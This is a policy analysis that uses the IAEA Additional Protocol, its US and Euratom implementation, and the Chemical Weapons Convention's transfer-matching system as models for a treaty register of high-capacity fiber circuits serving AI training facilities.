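| Buildings, Annex I activities, research, uranium mines, stocks of unprocessed uranium and thorium, and nuclear plans for the next ten years | Within 180 days of the Protocol's entry into force, with updates by May 15 each year for the previous calendar year |
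| Exports of Annex II items | Within 60 days of the end of each quarter |
| Confirmation of an import | Within 60 days of the IAEA's request |
| Further processing of certain radioactive waste | 180 days before the work starts |
| Activities at places outside a site | "In a timely fashion" after a request |
| Clarifications | No fixed deadline |

Under the annual cycle, if a company finishes a building on a nuclear site on January 2, 2027, the state need not report it until May 15, 2028, more than 16 months later. States report exports sooner, but can still take about five months to report one shipped on the first day of a quarter. The 90-day updates in the MIRI draft treaty would be quicker.

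Only the clause on waste containing plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 requires notice before the event. Someone who has separated these materials from the waste could move them quickly, so a report afterwards might come too late.

### Complementary access

Visits under the Protocol are called complementary access. Article 4 bars the IAEA from checking the declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors cannot simply visit every entry on the list. Their powers during a visit depend on the location.

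On a nuclear site, inspectors may visit any building to check that it contains no undeclared material or activity, even without grounds for suspicion. They may visit an Annex I factory or a private research laboratory only to resolve a question about the correctness and completeness of the declaration, or an inconsistency in it. A mismatch between an export report and the importing state's reply could justify such a visit. The IAEA must normally let the state explain before requesting access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

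Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice of a visit. If they are already working at a site, they can give two hours' notice to enter a building there, or less in exceptional cases. They may look around, take environmental samples and measure radiation, and at an Annex I factory they may examine production and shipping records. A state can ask for managed access, such as covering proprietary equipment, as long as inspectors can still answer their question.

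If the state cannot provide access to a factory, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means. The IAEA can also name any other location in the country for environmental sampling. Work with uranium and plutonium leaves particles that a swab can pick up years later, so a brief visit is useful even after the equipment is gone.

### No general duty to report supporting infrastructure

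The Protocol requires states to describe whole nuclear sites, but it does not require them to declare the power grid, the telecom network or their operators merely because a site depends on them.

The definition of a site in Article 18.b comes closest to covering telecom equipment. It includes installations "co-located" with a nuclear facility that provide or use essential services. The guidelines apply this to electrical substations, water treatment and workshops on the site, but exclude normal utilities located elsewhere. They also suggest including a building just outside the usual boundary if it provides an essential service, such as computing. Ownership should not affect whether a building is included. A telecom equipment building inside the fence would therefore be declared, but the cable would not be declared beyond the site.

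Article 2.b.(ii) can cover locations outside a nuclear site, but only when the IAEA asks about a particular location. Article 2.a.(ii) lets the IAEA and a state agree on further operational information about nuclear facilities, such as crane movements or maintenance schedules, but the state can refuse. Article 14 protects the IAEA's own communications by requiring that inspectors be able to contact headquarters and transmit data from their cameras and instruments.

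In an early draft from 1995, the IAEA's staff proposed that states report activities at any other location "directly related to the operation of facilities", along with the address and production capacity. That could have been read to include a dedicated power plant or communications supplier. By May 1996, the staff had replaced the broad wording with a list of specified items, and the negotiations then focused on what belonged on the list.

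### What governments resisted

Governments objected most strongly to reporting on private companies. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, Germany complained in December 1995 that many separate bodies in industry and science planned and financed nuclear work, most of which required no registration or license. Japan added that governments could not usually obtain such research information from companies or guarantee that it was correct. A government asked to report fiber that a cloud company owns, or that a railway has leased out, could make both objections.

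Several governments wanted an exception in the Protocol. Belgium suggested making the duty to report subject to national law, and Argentina and Egypt proposed references to constitutional obligations. The IAEA's staff answered that a state could then neutralize the Protocol by passing a law. The compromise was a duty to make "every reasonable effort". Canada argued that this weaker duty made a constitutional exception unnecessary, and the final text has none. Mexico warned that the phrase was imprecise and could create loopholes, while Britain and the committee's chairman insisted that it was a serious obligation.

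The compromise kept domestic law from overriding the Protocol, but it still allowed a government to report that it had tried and failed. Some states have narrowed that gap through domestic regulations. British regulations, for instance, require companies unknown to the government to identify themselves, according to *Additional protocol with the IAEA*, a page from the UK's nuclear regulator, ONR.

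Concerns about commercial secrecy led to a compromise on production figures. The May 1996 draft asked for each factory's annual production and approximate capacity. Belgium would accept reporting capacity but said firms would be reluctant to release actual output. The United States wanted both, because a large gap between them might point to undeclared work. Germany thought rough estimates would be enough. The committee settled on "scale of operations", which lets a state give an approximate figure. Carriers would probably make a similar distinction between a circuit's installed capacity and the traffic a customer sends over it.

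The negotiators also reduced reporting on imports. Under the early drafts, states would have provided information on actual imports where it was available. Germany, Egypt, Switzerland and Spain proposed deleting this, while the United States, Britain and several others wanted to keep it. Under the final text, exporting states report every shipment of listed items, and importing states provide information only when the IAEA requests it. This spares governments a second set of routine reports, but the IAEA has to decide which shipments to ask about.

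The dispute most relevant to fiber was over materials with both nuclear and ordinary uses. Australia, New Zealand and Austria wanted Annex I to include facilities that recover tritium, which is used in thermonuclear weapons, and other delegations wanted to add beryllium. Japan, Canada and France opposed including tritium. The IAEA's staff argued strongly for including tritium, beryllium and boron-10, then agreed to drop all three. The chairman could only encourage states to report them voluntarily. High-capacity circuits have far more innocent uses than tritium, so a proposal to declare all such circuits would probably meet stronger resistance.

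### Lists that nobody updates

The committee avoided a long technical negotiation over Annex II by adopting an existing list from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. The list still needed to be kept up to date. Article 16 allows the Board to amend either annex on the advice of a group of experts, which the Board sets up and which is open to all member states. The change applies to every Protocol after four months, and states do not have to ratify it.

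Mayhew found that by 2022, 25 years after the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, no one had used the procedure for amending its annexes. Mayhew's institute, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, examined 38 technologies missing from the annexes and published case studies of 12. One existing entry defines reactor pumps by an American engineering standard that has since changed. Mayhew suggests that experts might now remove nuclear-grade graphite from the annexes, because it has become so widely available that reports about it may no longer help inspectors.

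A circuit threshold could have the same problem as graphite. Inspectors learn little from a report on a common product unless they also know who is using it and for what. Optical equipment is also changing quickly, so if a treaty fixed a capacity threshold in an annex and its members failed to revise it, more and more circuits would exceed it and each declaration would become less informative.

### South Korea's disclosure and Iran's halt

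A new duty to declare can prompt a state to disclose past nuclear work, as it did in South Korea. The country's Protocol entered into force on February 19, 2004, which made its first declarations due that August. That month, the government told the IAEA that scientists at a state research institute had used lasers to enrich a small amount of uranium in 2000. South Korea should already have reported the experiments under its older safeguards agreement. The inspectors' investigation also covered a plutonium experiment from the early 1980s. In November 2004, the IAEA's Board called the failures to report a matter of serious concern but did not refer the case to the UN Security Council.

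The quantities were far too small for a weapon, and the government itself disclosed the enrichment. The case is good evidence that a broader declaration, backed by inspections, can prompt a state to investigate its own institutions and correct the record, but it is weaker evidence of how a government that has decided to lie would respond.

The IAEA can easily lose this information, as it has twice with Iran. Iran signed a Protocol in December 2003 and followed it without ratifying it until February 2006. It resumed in January 2016 under that period's nuclear deal and stopped again in February 2021. Each time Iran stopped, the IAEA lost both the broader declarations and the right to complementary access. Article 17 allows a state to apply its Protocol provisionally before it enters into force, which can give the IAEA information sooner but makes it easier for the state to withdraw. The IAEA's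 staff had warned in 1995 about relying on permission that states could withdraw.

Most countries are bound by an Additional Protocol. On December 31, 2025, Protocols were in force for 143 states and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear body. The table from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies gives 144 states because it counts Eswatini twice, once under its former name, Swaziland. Another 12 states, including Iran, had signed Protocols but not brought them into force.

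### Applying the clauses to circuits

A treaty on AI computing could use the Protocol's structure, which combines a full description of each site, a specific list of activities outside it, reports that a second state can confirm, and a right to ask questions. Annex I is the best model for including carriers, because it places a firm duty on the state even when a private company does the work. Article 2.b would be a poor model, because its duty is weaker when the owner is private, and private companies own much of the fiber between AI facilities, including the most important circuits to declare.

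There would be too many circuits for a state to usefully describe them all. Few companies in any country make centrifuge parts, but a single Zayo cable can hold 864 fiber pairs, each with many circuits. The duty would have to select circuits by what they connect, for example those with an AI facility at one end or both. It would then depend on an accurate list of AI facilities, and it would not cover a circuit between two undeclared sites.

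An undeclared 400 Gbit/s circuit is less suspicious than an undeclared centrifuge factory, because it may have a lawful use, such as a bank's backup line, or have been left out of the declaration by clerical error. Inspectors would need chip or power records before they could treat it as a serious lead.

Upgrades to fiber links are even harder to fit into the Protocol's reporting schedule. A new nuclear building takes months to construct and often shows up on satellite images, whereas new terminals for dark fiber can be installed in an existing room. The advance notice that states give before processing waste is a better model for these upgrades than the yearly update on buildings.

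| Nuclear clause | Equivalent for circuits | Where the analogy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings on a site, with a map: Article 2.a.(iii) | Every entry room, outgoing cable and terminal at an AI facility | The map would show where a cable leaves but not where it ends. New terminals can raise capacity without changing the map. |
| Annex I activities: Article 2.a.(iv) | Supplying fiber to an AI facility, or running terminals on it | Annex I activities are rare, while selling transmission is an ordinary business. A state need not declare a factory that makes nothing, but an idle circuit could carry a training run the next day. |
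| Annex II exports, with confirmation on request: Article 2.a.(ix) | A report from the state at one end, which the state at the other end confirms | A shipment happens once, but a circuit lasts for years and its capacity changes. A domestic circuit has no second state to confirm it. |
| Private research: Article 2.b.(i) | Fiber that cloud companies own or control | The nuclear clause covers a narrow area of research. Private networks carry much of the traffic between AI facilities. |
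| Functionally related places outside a site: Article 2.b.(ii) | Questions about a building at the far end of a circuit | The nuclear clause looks mainly for activities near a site, while linked AI facilities can be 700 miles apart. Without a circuit record, the treaty body may not know which building to ask about. |
| Clarifications: Article 2.c | Requests for contracts, port records or strand counts | The supplier of dark fiber may not know the capacity, so the state may have to ask the customer. |
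| Annual and quarterly reports: Article 3 | Regular updates, with advance notice of large upgrades | A circuit can be installed, used for training and disconnected between two annual reports. |
| Complementary access: Article 4 | Short-notice visits to the terminals at both ends | Nuclear work leaves particles to sample. A disconnected circuit may leave only logs and invoices, which its users can alter or delete. |
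| Amendment of the annexes: Article 16 | Changes to the capacity threshold | Circuit speeds rise faster than nuclear technology changes, so a neglected threshold would become outdated sooner. |

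## How the United States and Euratom pass Additional Protocol duties to firms

The Additional Protocol requires governments to declare information that companies often hold. In the United States, federal regulations require companies to report this information each year. In the European Union, the member states share the work with Euratom.

### From signature to the first company reports

The United States had no obligation to accept an Additional Protocol, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes it as a nuclear-weapon state. It signed one to encourage other countries to join and to show that joining would not put their industries at a disadvantage, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additional Protocol Regulations* (2008). The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, also proposed the 2024 reporting rule for AI clusters.

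| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 12, 1998 | The United States signs the Protocol in Vienna |
| May 9, 2002 | The president sends it to the Senate |
| March 31, 2004 | The Senate consents to ratification, with conditions |
| December 18, 2006 | The president signs the implementing act |
| February 4, 2008 | Executive Order 13458 directs agencies to issue regulations |
| October 31, 2008 | The Commerce Department's regulations, 15 CFR Parts 781 to 786, take effect |
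| December 1, 2008 | The first company reports are due |
| January 6, 2009 | The Protocol enters into force |

The United States' signing of the Additional Protocol did not itself bind companies. They had to report only once the regulations took effect, more than ten years later, and then had a month to file.

The first reports were due before the Protocol entered into force, so the government already had them when its own 180-day deadline began. The MIRI draft treaty would give a state 120 days to register its chip clusters. A country could hardly pass a law, write regulations and collect reports in that time unless it did most of the work before ratifying.

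### What a company files

The Commerce regulations reproduce the list of activities in the Protocol's Annex I. An American company that carries out any of them, such as making nuclear-grade graphite, must complete Form AP-5, which covers its location, production capacity and actual production. The company certifies the report on Form AP-1 and names a contact person on Form AP-2.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Information Regarding Reporting Requirements and Procedures* makes the owner, operator or a senior manager of the location responsible for filing. A company that is unsure whether the rules apply can ask the bureau, which must answer within 10 business days of receiving the request. If nothing has changed since its last report, the company can confirm this on a short form.

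The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Changes to Implement the Additional Protocol to the US/IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2008) sets parallel reporting rules for companies with a nuclear license. These companies still send their forms to the Commerce Department, which compiles the national declaration.

The American rules on private research are stricter than the Protocol's. The Protocol requires only "every reasonable effort" from a state, but a private laboratory working on enrichment must file Form AP-4 under the eCFR's *Reporting requirements*. A government can therefore accept a weak duty to the treaty body and still impose a strict one on its companies, which partly answers the objection that governments cannot obtain private information.

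Companies also have earlier deadlines than the government:

| Information | Company's deadline | Government's deadline to the IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report | January 31 | May 15 |
| Exports of listed equipment | 15 days after the quarter ends | 60 days after the quarter ends |
| Confirmation of an import | 30 days after the bureau's notice | 60 days after the IAEA's request |
| Clarification | 15 days after the bureau's notice | No fixed deadline |

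The reports take little time. Companies and other organizations filed 308 forms for 2019, according to *Additional Protocol Regulations* (2021), the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal to move the paper forms online. The forms came from 63 locations and 11 nuclear sites, according to the bureau's *Additional Protocol to the U.S. - International Atomic Energy Agency Safeguards Agreement Report Forms* (2020). The bureau estimated that they took 920 hours in total, or about 6 hours per location and 48 per site, where the operator has to describe every building. It based the estimate on times a handful of companies had supplied in an earlier survey.

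The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023) lists 549 respondents but repeats the figure of 920 hours, so 549 is probably not the number of companies.

Preparing and storing the reports cost the companies about $43,000 in total. The government spent about $1.08 million a year on handling them and related work, including $800,000 for system maintenance and support. Inspections take more of a company's time than forms do. In 2008 the bureau forecast 576 hours of work for each IAEA visit.

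A circuit register would contain far more entries, but carriers already keep circuit records in databases for billing and repairs. The government would probably again bear the greater expense, since officials would have to reconcile differently formatted records from many companies.

### Review before the declaration goes to Vienna

Once a year, the Commerce Department combines the reports into a draft declaration, and other agencies vet every entry. Under the U.S. Code, the president must give Congress a list of the places and activities that a revised declaration would add or remove, at least 60 days before submitting it to the IAEA. The president must also certify that every agency with a national security interest in an entry has examined it. For a declaration due on May 15, Congress must receive the list by March 16, about six weeks after the companies' deadline.

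This procedure delays corrections. A company that discovers an error has 30 days to report it, but the bureau wrote in 2021 that it generally could not process corrections in time for the declaration. It also considered sending them to the IAEA separately impractical. The government can therefore know about an error months before the IAEA does.

Vetting circuit reports only once a year would cancel the benefit of having companies file them promptly. If a cloud company reported in June that it had added terminals to its dark fiber, the treaty body would not learn of the extra capacity until the following May.

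### Records and penalties

Companies must keep their supporting records for three years. The U.S. Code's *Recordkeeping violations* makes it unlawful to "willfully" fail or refuse to keep records, submit a report or let the government copy records. The requirement that a violation be willful protects a company that unintentionally overlooks a form, but also makes violations harder to prove.

The implementing act originally capped the civil penalty at $25,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, according to a summary of the U.S. Code's *Penalties*. The Commerce Department's *Civil Monetary Penalty Adjustments for Inflation* (2024) raised the cap to $39,106, effective January 15, 2025. The regulations also provide for criminal proceedings.

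At that rate, a company that withheld a report for a full year could owe about $14.3 million. That penalty would ruin a small graphite maker, but it is less than 1.5% of what Google agreed to pay for Verizon's dark fiber. A developer hiding a prohibited training run might treat the penalty as a business expense.

The bureau checks compliance partly by sending companies requests for information, which they have 30 days to answer. In 2008 it expected to send about 25 a year. These requests help with companies the bureau already knows. To estimate how many others the rules would cover, the Commerce Department built a survey list from three earlier publications. The survey and a review of nuclear licensees pointed to 129 locations and sites, compared with the 74 that reported for 2019.

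The difference could mean that the first estimate was too high, that activity had declined or that some companies were not reporting. Only one of the 308 forms for 2019 concerned private research on enrichment and related subjects. Without another source, the government cannot easily tell whether such research is rare or laboratories are failing to report it, so domestic regulators, like the IAEA, have trouble checking that declarations are complete.

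### The national security exclusion

The American Protocol contains an exclusion that is not in the IAEA's template. The United States accepted all of the template's measures except where they would give the IAEA access to activities "of direct national security significance", or to locations or information associated with them. In the implementing act, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty—United States Additional Protocol Implementation*, Congress likewise found that the United States will neither declare such locations, information and activities nor allow inspections of them.

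The right belongs to the United States, which decides for itself what qualifies. A company cannot invoke the right to avoid filing a report, but it can ask officials to protect sensitive information. In practice, the agencies that vet the declaration can remove an entry. The act bars the declaration from including any current or former Defense or Energy Department location of direct national security significance. The Commerce regulations also exempt all locations of those two departments, the State Department and the CIA, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Additional Protocol* page.

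Congress also used the exclusion to restrict inspection methods. The IAEA may take environmental samples in the United States only if the president determines, among other things, that sampling is necessary to better detect secret nuclear work in a non-nuclear-weapon state. Under the act, setting a good example for other countries is not a sufficient reason. This makes sampling in the United States very unlikely, even at an ordinary commercial site.

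An equivalent clause for circuits would remove some commercial facilities' connections from the register, as well as military sites. Suppose a 25,600 Gbit/s circuit connects a commercial AI facility to a data center that an intelligence agency uses. The government would omit the intelligence site and would also have to omit the circuit from the commercial facility's entry, because the circuit's far end would reveal the site. The treaty body would see one fewer connection at the commercial facility and could not tell whether the government had excluded the circuit or the company had concealed it.

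The case for the exclusion is serious, because an adversary could use a list of circuits to learn which military sites handle the most data and which cables to cut. Two of the Senate's conditions for consenting to the Additional Protocol concerned the protection of sensitive sites, and the president had to certify that the government would meet both before the United States could ratify. The Senate seems very unlikely to approve an AI treaty with weaker protection, and China would probably make similar demands. A register limited to commercial circuits would still cover many of the largest AI facilities.

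However, the nuclear exclusion does little harm to the IAEA's work, because the United States may lawfully have nuclear weapons and inspectors are not there to find a secret weapons program. States that have promised not to build nuclear weapons must accept the template without this exclusion. An AI agreement would restrict training by the United States and China themselves, and a military or intelligence site would be an obvious place to break it.

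The exclusion would also be difficult to keep narrow. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle sell cloud services to the Pentagon under a contract signed in 2022, so a government could argue that many of their commercial circuits are associated with national security work.

An exclusion copied word for word would therefore remove the duty to declare where a violation would be easiest to hide. A narrower version could let a state withhold the end points and routes of military circuits but require it to declare their number and total capacity. Omitting a circuit would then make the total false, and rapid growth in the total would give other states a reason to ask questions. Inspectors would still need some access to the sites to check the total.

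### Euratom as a second reader

The Euratom Treaty lets the European Commission require nuclear operators to keep and produce accounting records for nuclear material, and the Commission sends its own inspectors. It can penalize operators directly, with measures ranging from a warning to withdrawing their nuclear material.

Thirteen EU countries, Euratom and the IAEA signed a joint Protocol on September 22, 1998. The text, in the Centre for International Law's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement Between the Republic of Austria* (1998), divides the declarations among them:

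| Who declares to the IAEA | Main subjects |
|---|---|
| Each member state | Factories listed in Annex I, government and private research without nuclear material, exports and import confirmations, ten-year plans |
| Euratom | Uranium and thorium mines, unprocessed uranium and thorium, nuclear material exempt from regular inspections |
| Both | Buildings on nuclear sites, certain radioactive waste |

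Euratom mostly declares nuclear material, for which it already keeps accounts. The member states declare research and manufacturing, which fall largely outside those accounts.

The Commission mainly contributes records that do not depend on a national government. If a state declared a building as an empty warehouse while the operator's accounts showed uranium there, the Commission could notice the conflict. It also receives advance notice of IAEA visits to nuclear sites, and its inspectors may go along if they do not delay the visit. The additional review does not extend the deadlines, which are the same as in the IAEA's template.

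This second check does not cover equipment factories and exports, where it would be most useful as a model for carriers. Each member state alone declares these, and the IAEA has to notify only the state before visiting a factory. A regional body that divided the work this way would examine the AI facilities but leave the companies that supply their circuits to national governments.

Copying Euratom's treatment of exports would create another gap. Member states report shipments of listed equipment only when the equipment leaves Euratom's territory, so they do not report a shipment from Germany to the Netherlands. If an AI agreement treated the European Union as one area in the same way, cross-border reports would omit a circuit between Frankfurt and Amsterdam, even if it connected two large AI facilities.

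### What a telecom law would need

The American nuclear rules apply to companies based on what they do at a location, whether or not they hold a license. A telecom law could likewise apply to anyone who runs the terminals on a circuit to an AI facility, anyone who owns the fiber that carries it, and the landlord who connects the cable inside a shared building. This would cover cloud companies, railways and power utilities that carrier licensing misses.

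The implementing act defines a "person" to include foreign governments and their agencies located in the United States. Similar wording would cover the American office of a foreign state-owned carrier, though it would not by itself give officials access to records the carrier keeps abroad.

Regulators would need the power to demand and copy contracts, port assignments and strand counts. The law should require companies to keep these records for the life of the contract and several years afterward. Three years would be too short, because a right to use fiber can last 20 years or more. Regulators would also need the power to enter equipment rooms. Executive Order 13458 lets the Commerce Department obtain warrants for nuclear visits, and a telecom law would need a similar procedure for companies that refuse consent.

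The nuclear act protects trade secrets in several ways. It exempts company reports from public disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. It also keeps workplace safety and environmental regulators out of IAEA visits to private facilities, so companies need not fear that a visit will lead to an unrelated fine. Once the owner has identified what is confidential, officials can cover equipment or remove papers before inspectors arrive. A circuit report could further limit the risk to trade secrets by leaving out prices and the content of traffic.

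Penalties would have to be large enough to matter to a cloud company. A law could tie the maximum fine to the contract's value or the company's revenue. It could also set a smaller fine for careless omissions, so that officials would not have to prove intent in every case.

Customer contracts may also forbid a carrier to disclose a circuit or even name the customer. Confidentiality clauses often allow disclosures that the law requires, but may not allow those a regulator asks a carrier to make voluntarily. The statute should therefore make reporting mandatory and override any clause that prohibits it. That would protect carriers in domestic courts, but a carrier with a contract under foreign law could still face a claim abroad for complying.

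## The Chemical Weapons Convention: matching the reports of two states

The American nuclear rules produced reports from only 74 locations and sites for 2019. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for a duty on the scale of a circuit register. It bans chemical weapons and requires its 193 member states to declare thousands of lawful chemical plants. The treaty body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, also compares exporting and importing states' reports of the same trade, and the two reports do not match for most of the larger transfers.

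### What chemical companies declare

Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention*, gives each state the right to make, use and trade toxic chemicals for purposes that the treaty does not prohibit. In return, each state must ensure that nobody on its territory uses them for anything else and must open the relevant plants to verification. The article also requires yearly declarations, as the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) restates. The report on past activities is due within 90 days after the end of the year.

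The Convention lists chemicals in three schedules and sets stricter rules for those that pose a greater risk, according to the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*. Schedule 1 contains chemicals that are easy to use as weapons and have few other uses. Schedule 2 covers important ingredients of weapons that industry uses in moderate amounts, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk.

The Convention also covers plants that make unscheduled "discrete organic chemicals". *15 C.F.R. Part 710* defines these chemicals as all identifiable carbon compounds except carbon's oxides, sulfides and metal carbonates. Plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt, but the Convention covers most other organic chemical plants above a certain size.

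In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) gives these figures for sites and inspections:

| Class | Example | Yearly amount above which a state declares the site | Declarable sites | Sites open to routine inspection | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 grams for most laboratories | 28 | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ink solvent and mustard gas ingredient | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 457 | 229 | 42 |
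| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used to make plastics | 30 tonnes | 400 | 374 | 10 |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Acetone | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 |
| Total | | | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 |

The unscheduled class makes up 84% of the sites. The Convention includes these plants because equipment that makes a pesticide or a drug could, with some changes, make a chemical weapon. Governments have already accepted a duty to report ordinary industrial capacity because of what it could make, and a fast circuit raises a similar concern.

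They accepted it partly because these declarations contain little detail. For an unscheduled plant, the state gives the site's location, its main activities and a broad range for its output, and does not have to name the chemicals. An agreement on circuits could similarly cover many circuits but require only the end points and a capacity band for each.

National law imposes the duty on companies. In Britain it applies to any company, university or individual that works with certain toxic chemicals, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Officials collect data from about 350 organizations a year. As under the American nuclear rules, the duty does not depend on holding a license.

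Inspectors rarely visit most of these sites. The OPCW carried out 241 industrial inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, cut the number during the pandemic, and planned only 200 for 2024. At the 2024 rate, inspectors would need more than 5 years to visit every inspectable Schedule 2 site once and about 32 years to visit every unscheduled plant. In March 2026, the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supported a return to 241 inspections a year.

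The inspections also show how often honest declarations contain errors. In 108 of the 200 inspections, the inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declaration. Three inspections were of unscheduled plants that did not qualify for inspection, because the declarations were wrong. Eleven raised issues that needed further attention, but none had an unresolved uncertainty on record. More than half of the inspected declarations needed more detail after nearly three decades of practice, so a new circuit register would probably do worse in its first years.

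### Comparing exports with imports

For Schedules 2 and 3, each state adds up its yearly exports and imports of each chemical by partner country. The OPCW then compares one state's exports with its partner's imports. According to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), a gap counts as a transfer discrepancy if one state declares an amount above the threshold and the other declares nothing, or if both declare the trade but their figures differ by more than the threshold. The threshold is 30 tonnes for a Schedule 3 chemical and between 1 kilogram and 1 tonne for a Schedule 2 chemical.

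States declared 1,613 such transfers for 2023, of which 807 were above the threshold. Discrepancies appeared in 567 of those 807 (70%), involving 89 states. The share for 2019 was 71% (581 of 817), and the Stimson Center found consistent rates in earlier years.

This comparison is stronger in one respect than the nuclear import check, because each state normally files its own figure before seeing the other's. In the nuclear check, the importing state sees the exporter's details before it answers. But the comparison is slow. States did not have to declare a shipment from January 2023 until the end of March 2024, and about a quarter of the 102 states that filed that year missed the deadline.

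### Why honest figures differ

The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists drafting errors among the most frequent causes of discrepancies. Officials mix up kilograms and tonnes, or enter liters where the form asks for weight. Some countries use a comma as the decimal mark, so "1,500 tonnes" can mean either one and a half tonnes or fifteen hundred.

Officials can also record the wrong chemical, partly because customs codes are too broad. Until 2017, phosgene shared a six-digit code with six other scheduled chemicals, including thionyl chloride, so officials could not tell from a customs record which of the seven had crossed the border. The World Customs Organization then introduced more specific codes for the 33 most traded scheduled chemicals. The OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017) includes a table of the changes.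 Two Schedule 3 chemicals still share a code in the new list.

Mixtures are another cause of mismatched reports. A state need not declare a mixture that contains 30% or less of a Schedule 3 chemical, but its own law may set a lower limit. One state can therefore declare a drum that another does not, without either breaking the rules. Some officials also report the weight of the whole mixture when they should count only the scheduled chemical in it.

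Weight thresholds can produce a mismatch even when both states use the same figure. The treaty's thresholds apply to national totals, but some governments apply them to each company. In an example from the OPCW, the exporting state counts only companies that each export more than 1 tonne and declares 1.2 tonnes, while the importing state declares 2.6 tonnes of the same chemical. The 1.4-tonne gap arises without any concealment, because the exporting state's total omits small exporters.

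Other mismatches arise from where and when chemicals are shipped. An exporter may list as the destination a country that the chemical only passed through, or a government may not know about goods that entered its free port. If a shipment leaves in December and arrives in January, the two states declare it under different years.

Several of these causes can combine. Suppose state A exports triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical common in cosmetics, to state B. State A's law counts mixtures containing more than 10% of the chemical, while state B uses the treaty's limit of 30%.

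| Shipment | State A declares for 2025 (tonnes) | State B declares for 2025 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Pure chemical, sent and received in 2025 | 100 | 100 |
| Pure chemical, sent on December 29, 2025 and received in January 2026 | 25 | 0 |
| 80 tonnes of a mixture that is 25% triethanolamine | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 145 | 100 |

Both declarations are honest, but they differ by 45 tonnes, which is above the 30-tonne threshold. Neither the late shipment nor the mixture alone would have exceeded the threshold. Once the states explain the late shipment, the OPCW subtracts its 25 tonnes, and the remaining 20-tonne gap falls below the threshold.

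State B could also claim that the 25 tonnes arrived in January if it had received them in December and hidden them. If the claim were true, its 2026 declaration should show 25 tonnes more than state A exported to it that year. But a 25-tonne gap is below the threshold, so the routine comparison would not show whether the gap was there. Someone at the OPCW would have to remember the explanation and check for the extra 25 tonnes.

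### Attempts to reduce the mismatches

The OPCW's members began by defining "import" and "export", which had no agreed meaning among states. In 2008 they decided that an import, for these declarations, is the physical movement of a chemical into a state's territory from another state. The World Trade Organization (WTO) quotes the decision and explains that it was meant to reduce discrepancies.

In 2017 the OPCW's staff reviewed the explanations that states had given for their 2015 mismatches. The most common causes were differences in how states applied the agreed rules and collected their data. The staff then surveyed governments on where their figures came from and which thresholds they used. They now also send each state a letter about its discrepancies, with a form where officials choose a cause from a list and can correct their figure. Governments also compare methods, as 28 officials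 from 16 states did at a workshop in Spain in October 2024 (OPCW, 2025).

None of this has noticeably reduced the share of transfers that fail to match, at least through the 2023 figures. Weak national law is one likely reason. By July 2023, only 67% of member states had complete legislation on reporting Schedule 2 transfers, and 68% had it for Schedule 3 (OPCW, 2024). A better form helps a government explain a gap, but it does not provide data that companies were never required to report. The published count also does not show how many of the 567 discrepancies the replies later resolved.

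The form's menu includes "not identified", which a state selects if it has checked its records and found no error. If both states choose it, the gap remains and neither has admitted a mistake. These cases deserve an inspector's attention, but they are hard to pick out among hundreds of clerical mismatches, and a government that concealed a large import would add only one entry to a list of 567.

Reports of Schedule 1 transfers match far better. States declared 29 transfers for 2023, and the sending and receiving states had both notified and declared 28 of them. Both governments must notify the OPCW of every transfer, however small, at least 30 days beforehand. American exporters must tell the Bureau of Industry and Security 45 days ahead, which gives the government time to notify the OPCW. The two states therefore report the same identifiable transfer rather than totals they calculate separately.

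Reporting each transfer individually is probably a large part of the reason, though states also take more care over 29 transfers of highly dangerous chemicals than over 807 shipments of industrial goods. In a comparison with larger numbers, China has declared 153,677 chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China, and Japan has declared 153,665, a difference of 12. The two states cooperate on recovering the weapons, which makes agreement easier than it would be between two customs offices.

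### One circuit with two descriptions

A carrier in state A sells a 400 Gbit/s circuit that ends at an AI facility in state B. The carrier's terminals put the traffic on a single 400 Gbit/s wavelength, and the carrier reports one circuit. At the other end, the terminals split the wavelength into four 100 Gbit/s ports, and a different carrier reports four ports. The table shows how the entries would compare under different rules.

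| What state B reports | Comparison with state A's single 400 Gbit/s circuit |
|---|---|
| 4 × 100 Gbit/s, with no threshold for each circuit | The capacities match, but the number of circuits does not |
| Nothing, because state B declares only circuits above 300 Gbit/s | A gap of 400 Gbit/s |
| 800 Gbit/s, because state B adds the two directions together | A gap of 400 Gbit/s |
| One pair of bare strands | No capacity to compare |

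The first two mismatches are easy to prevent. States could add up all capacity between the same two buildings before applying the threshold, as the MIRI draft treaty does for capacity between machines. One 400 Gbit/s circuit would then count the same as four 100 Gbit/s circuits. The total would have to include all suppliers, because otherwise four carriers could each sell 100 Gbit/s and each believe it had nothing to report. Trading companies create the same problem in reporting chemical exports. Defining capacity as the rate in one direction would prevent the third mismatch.

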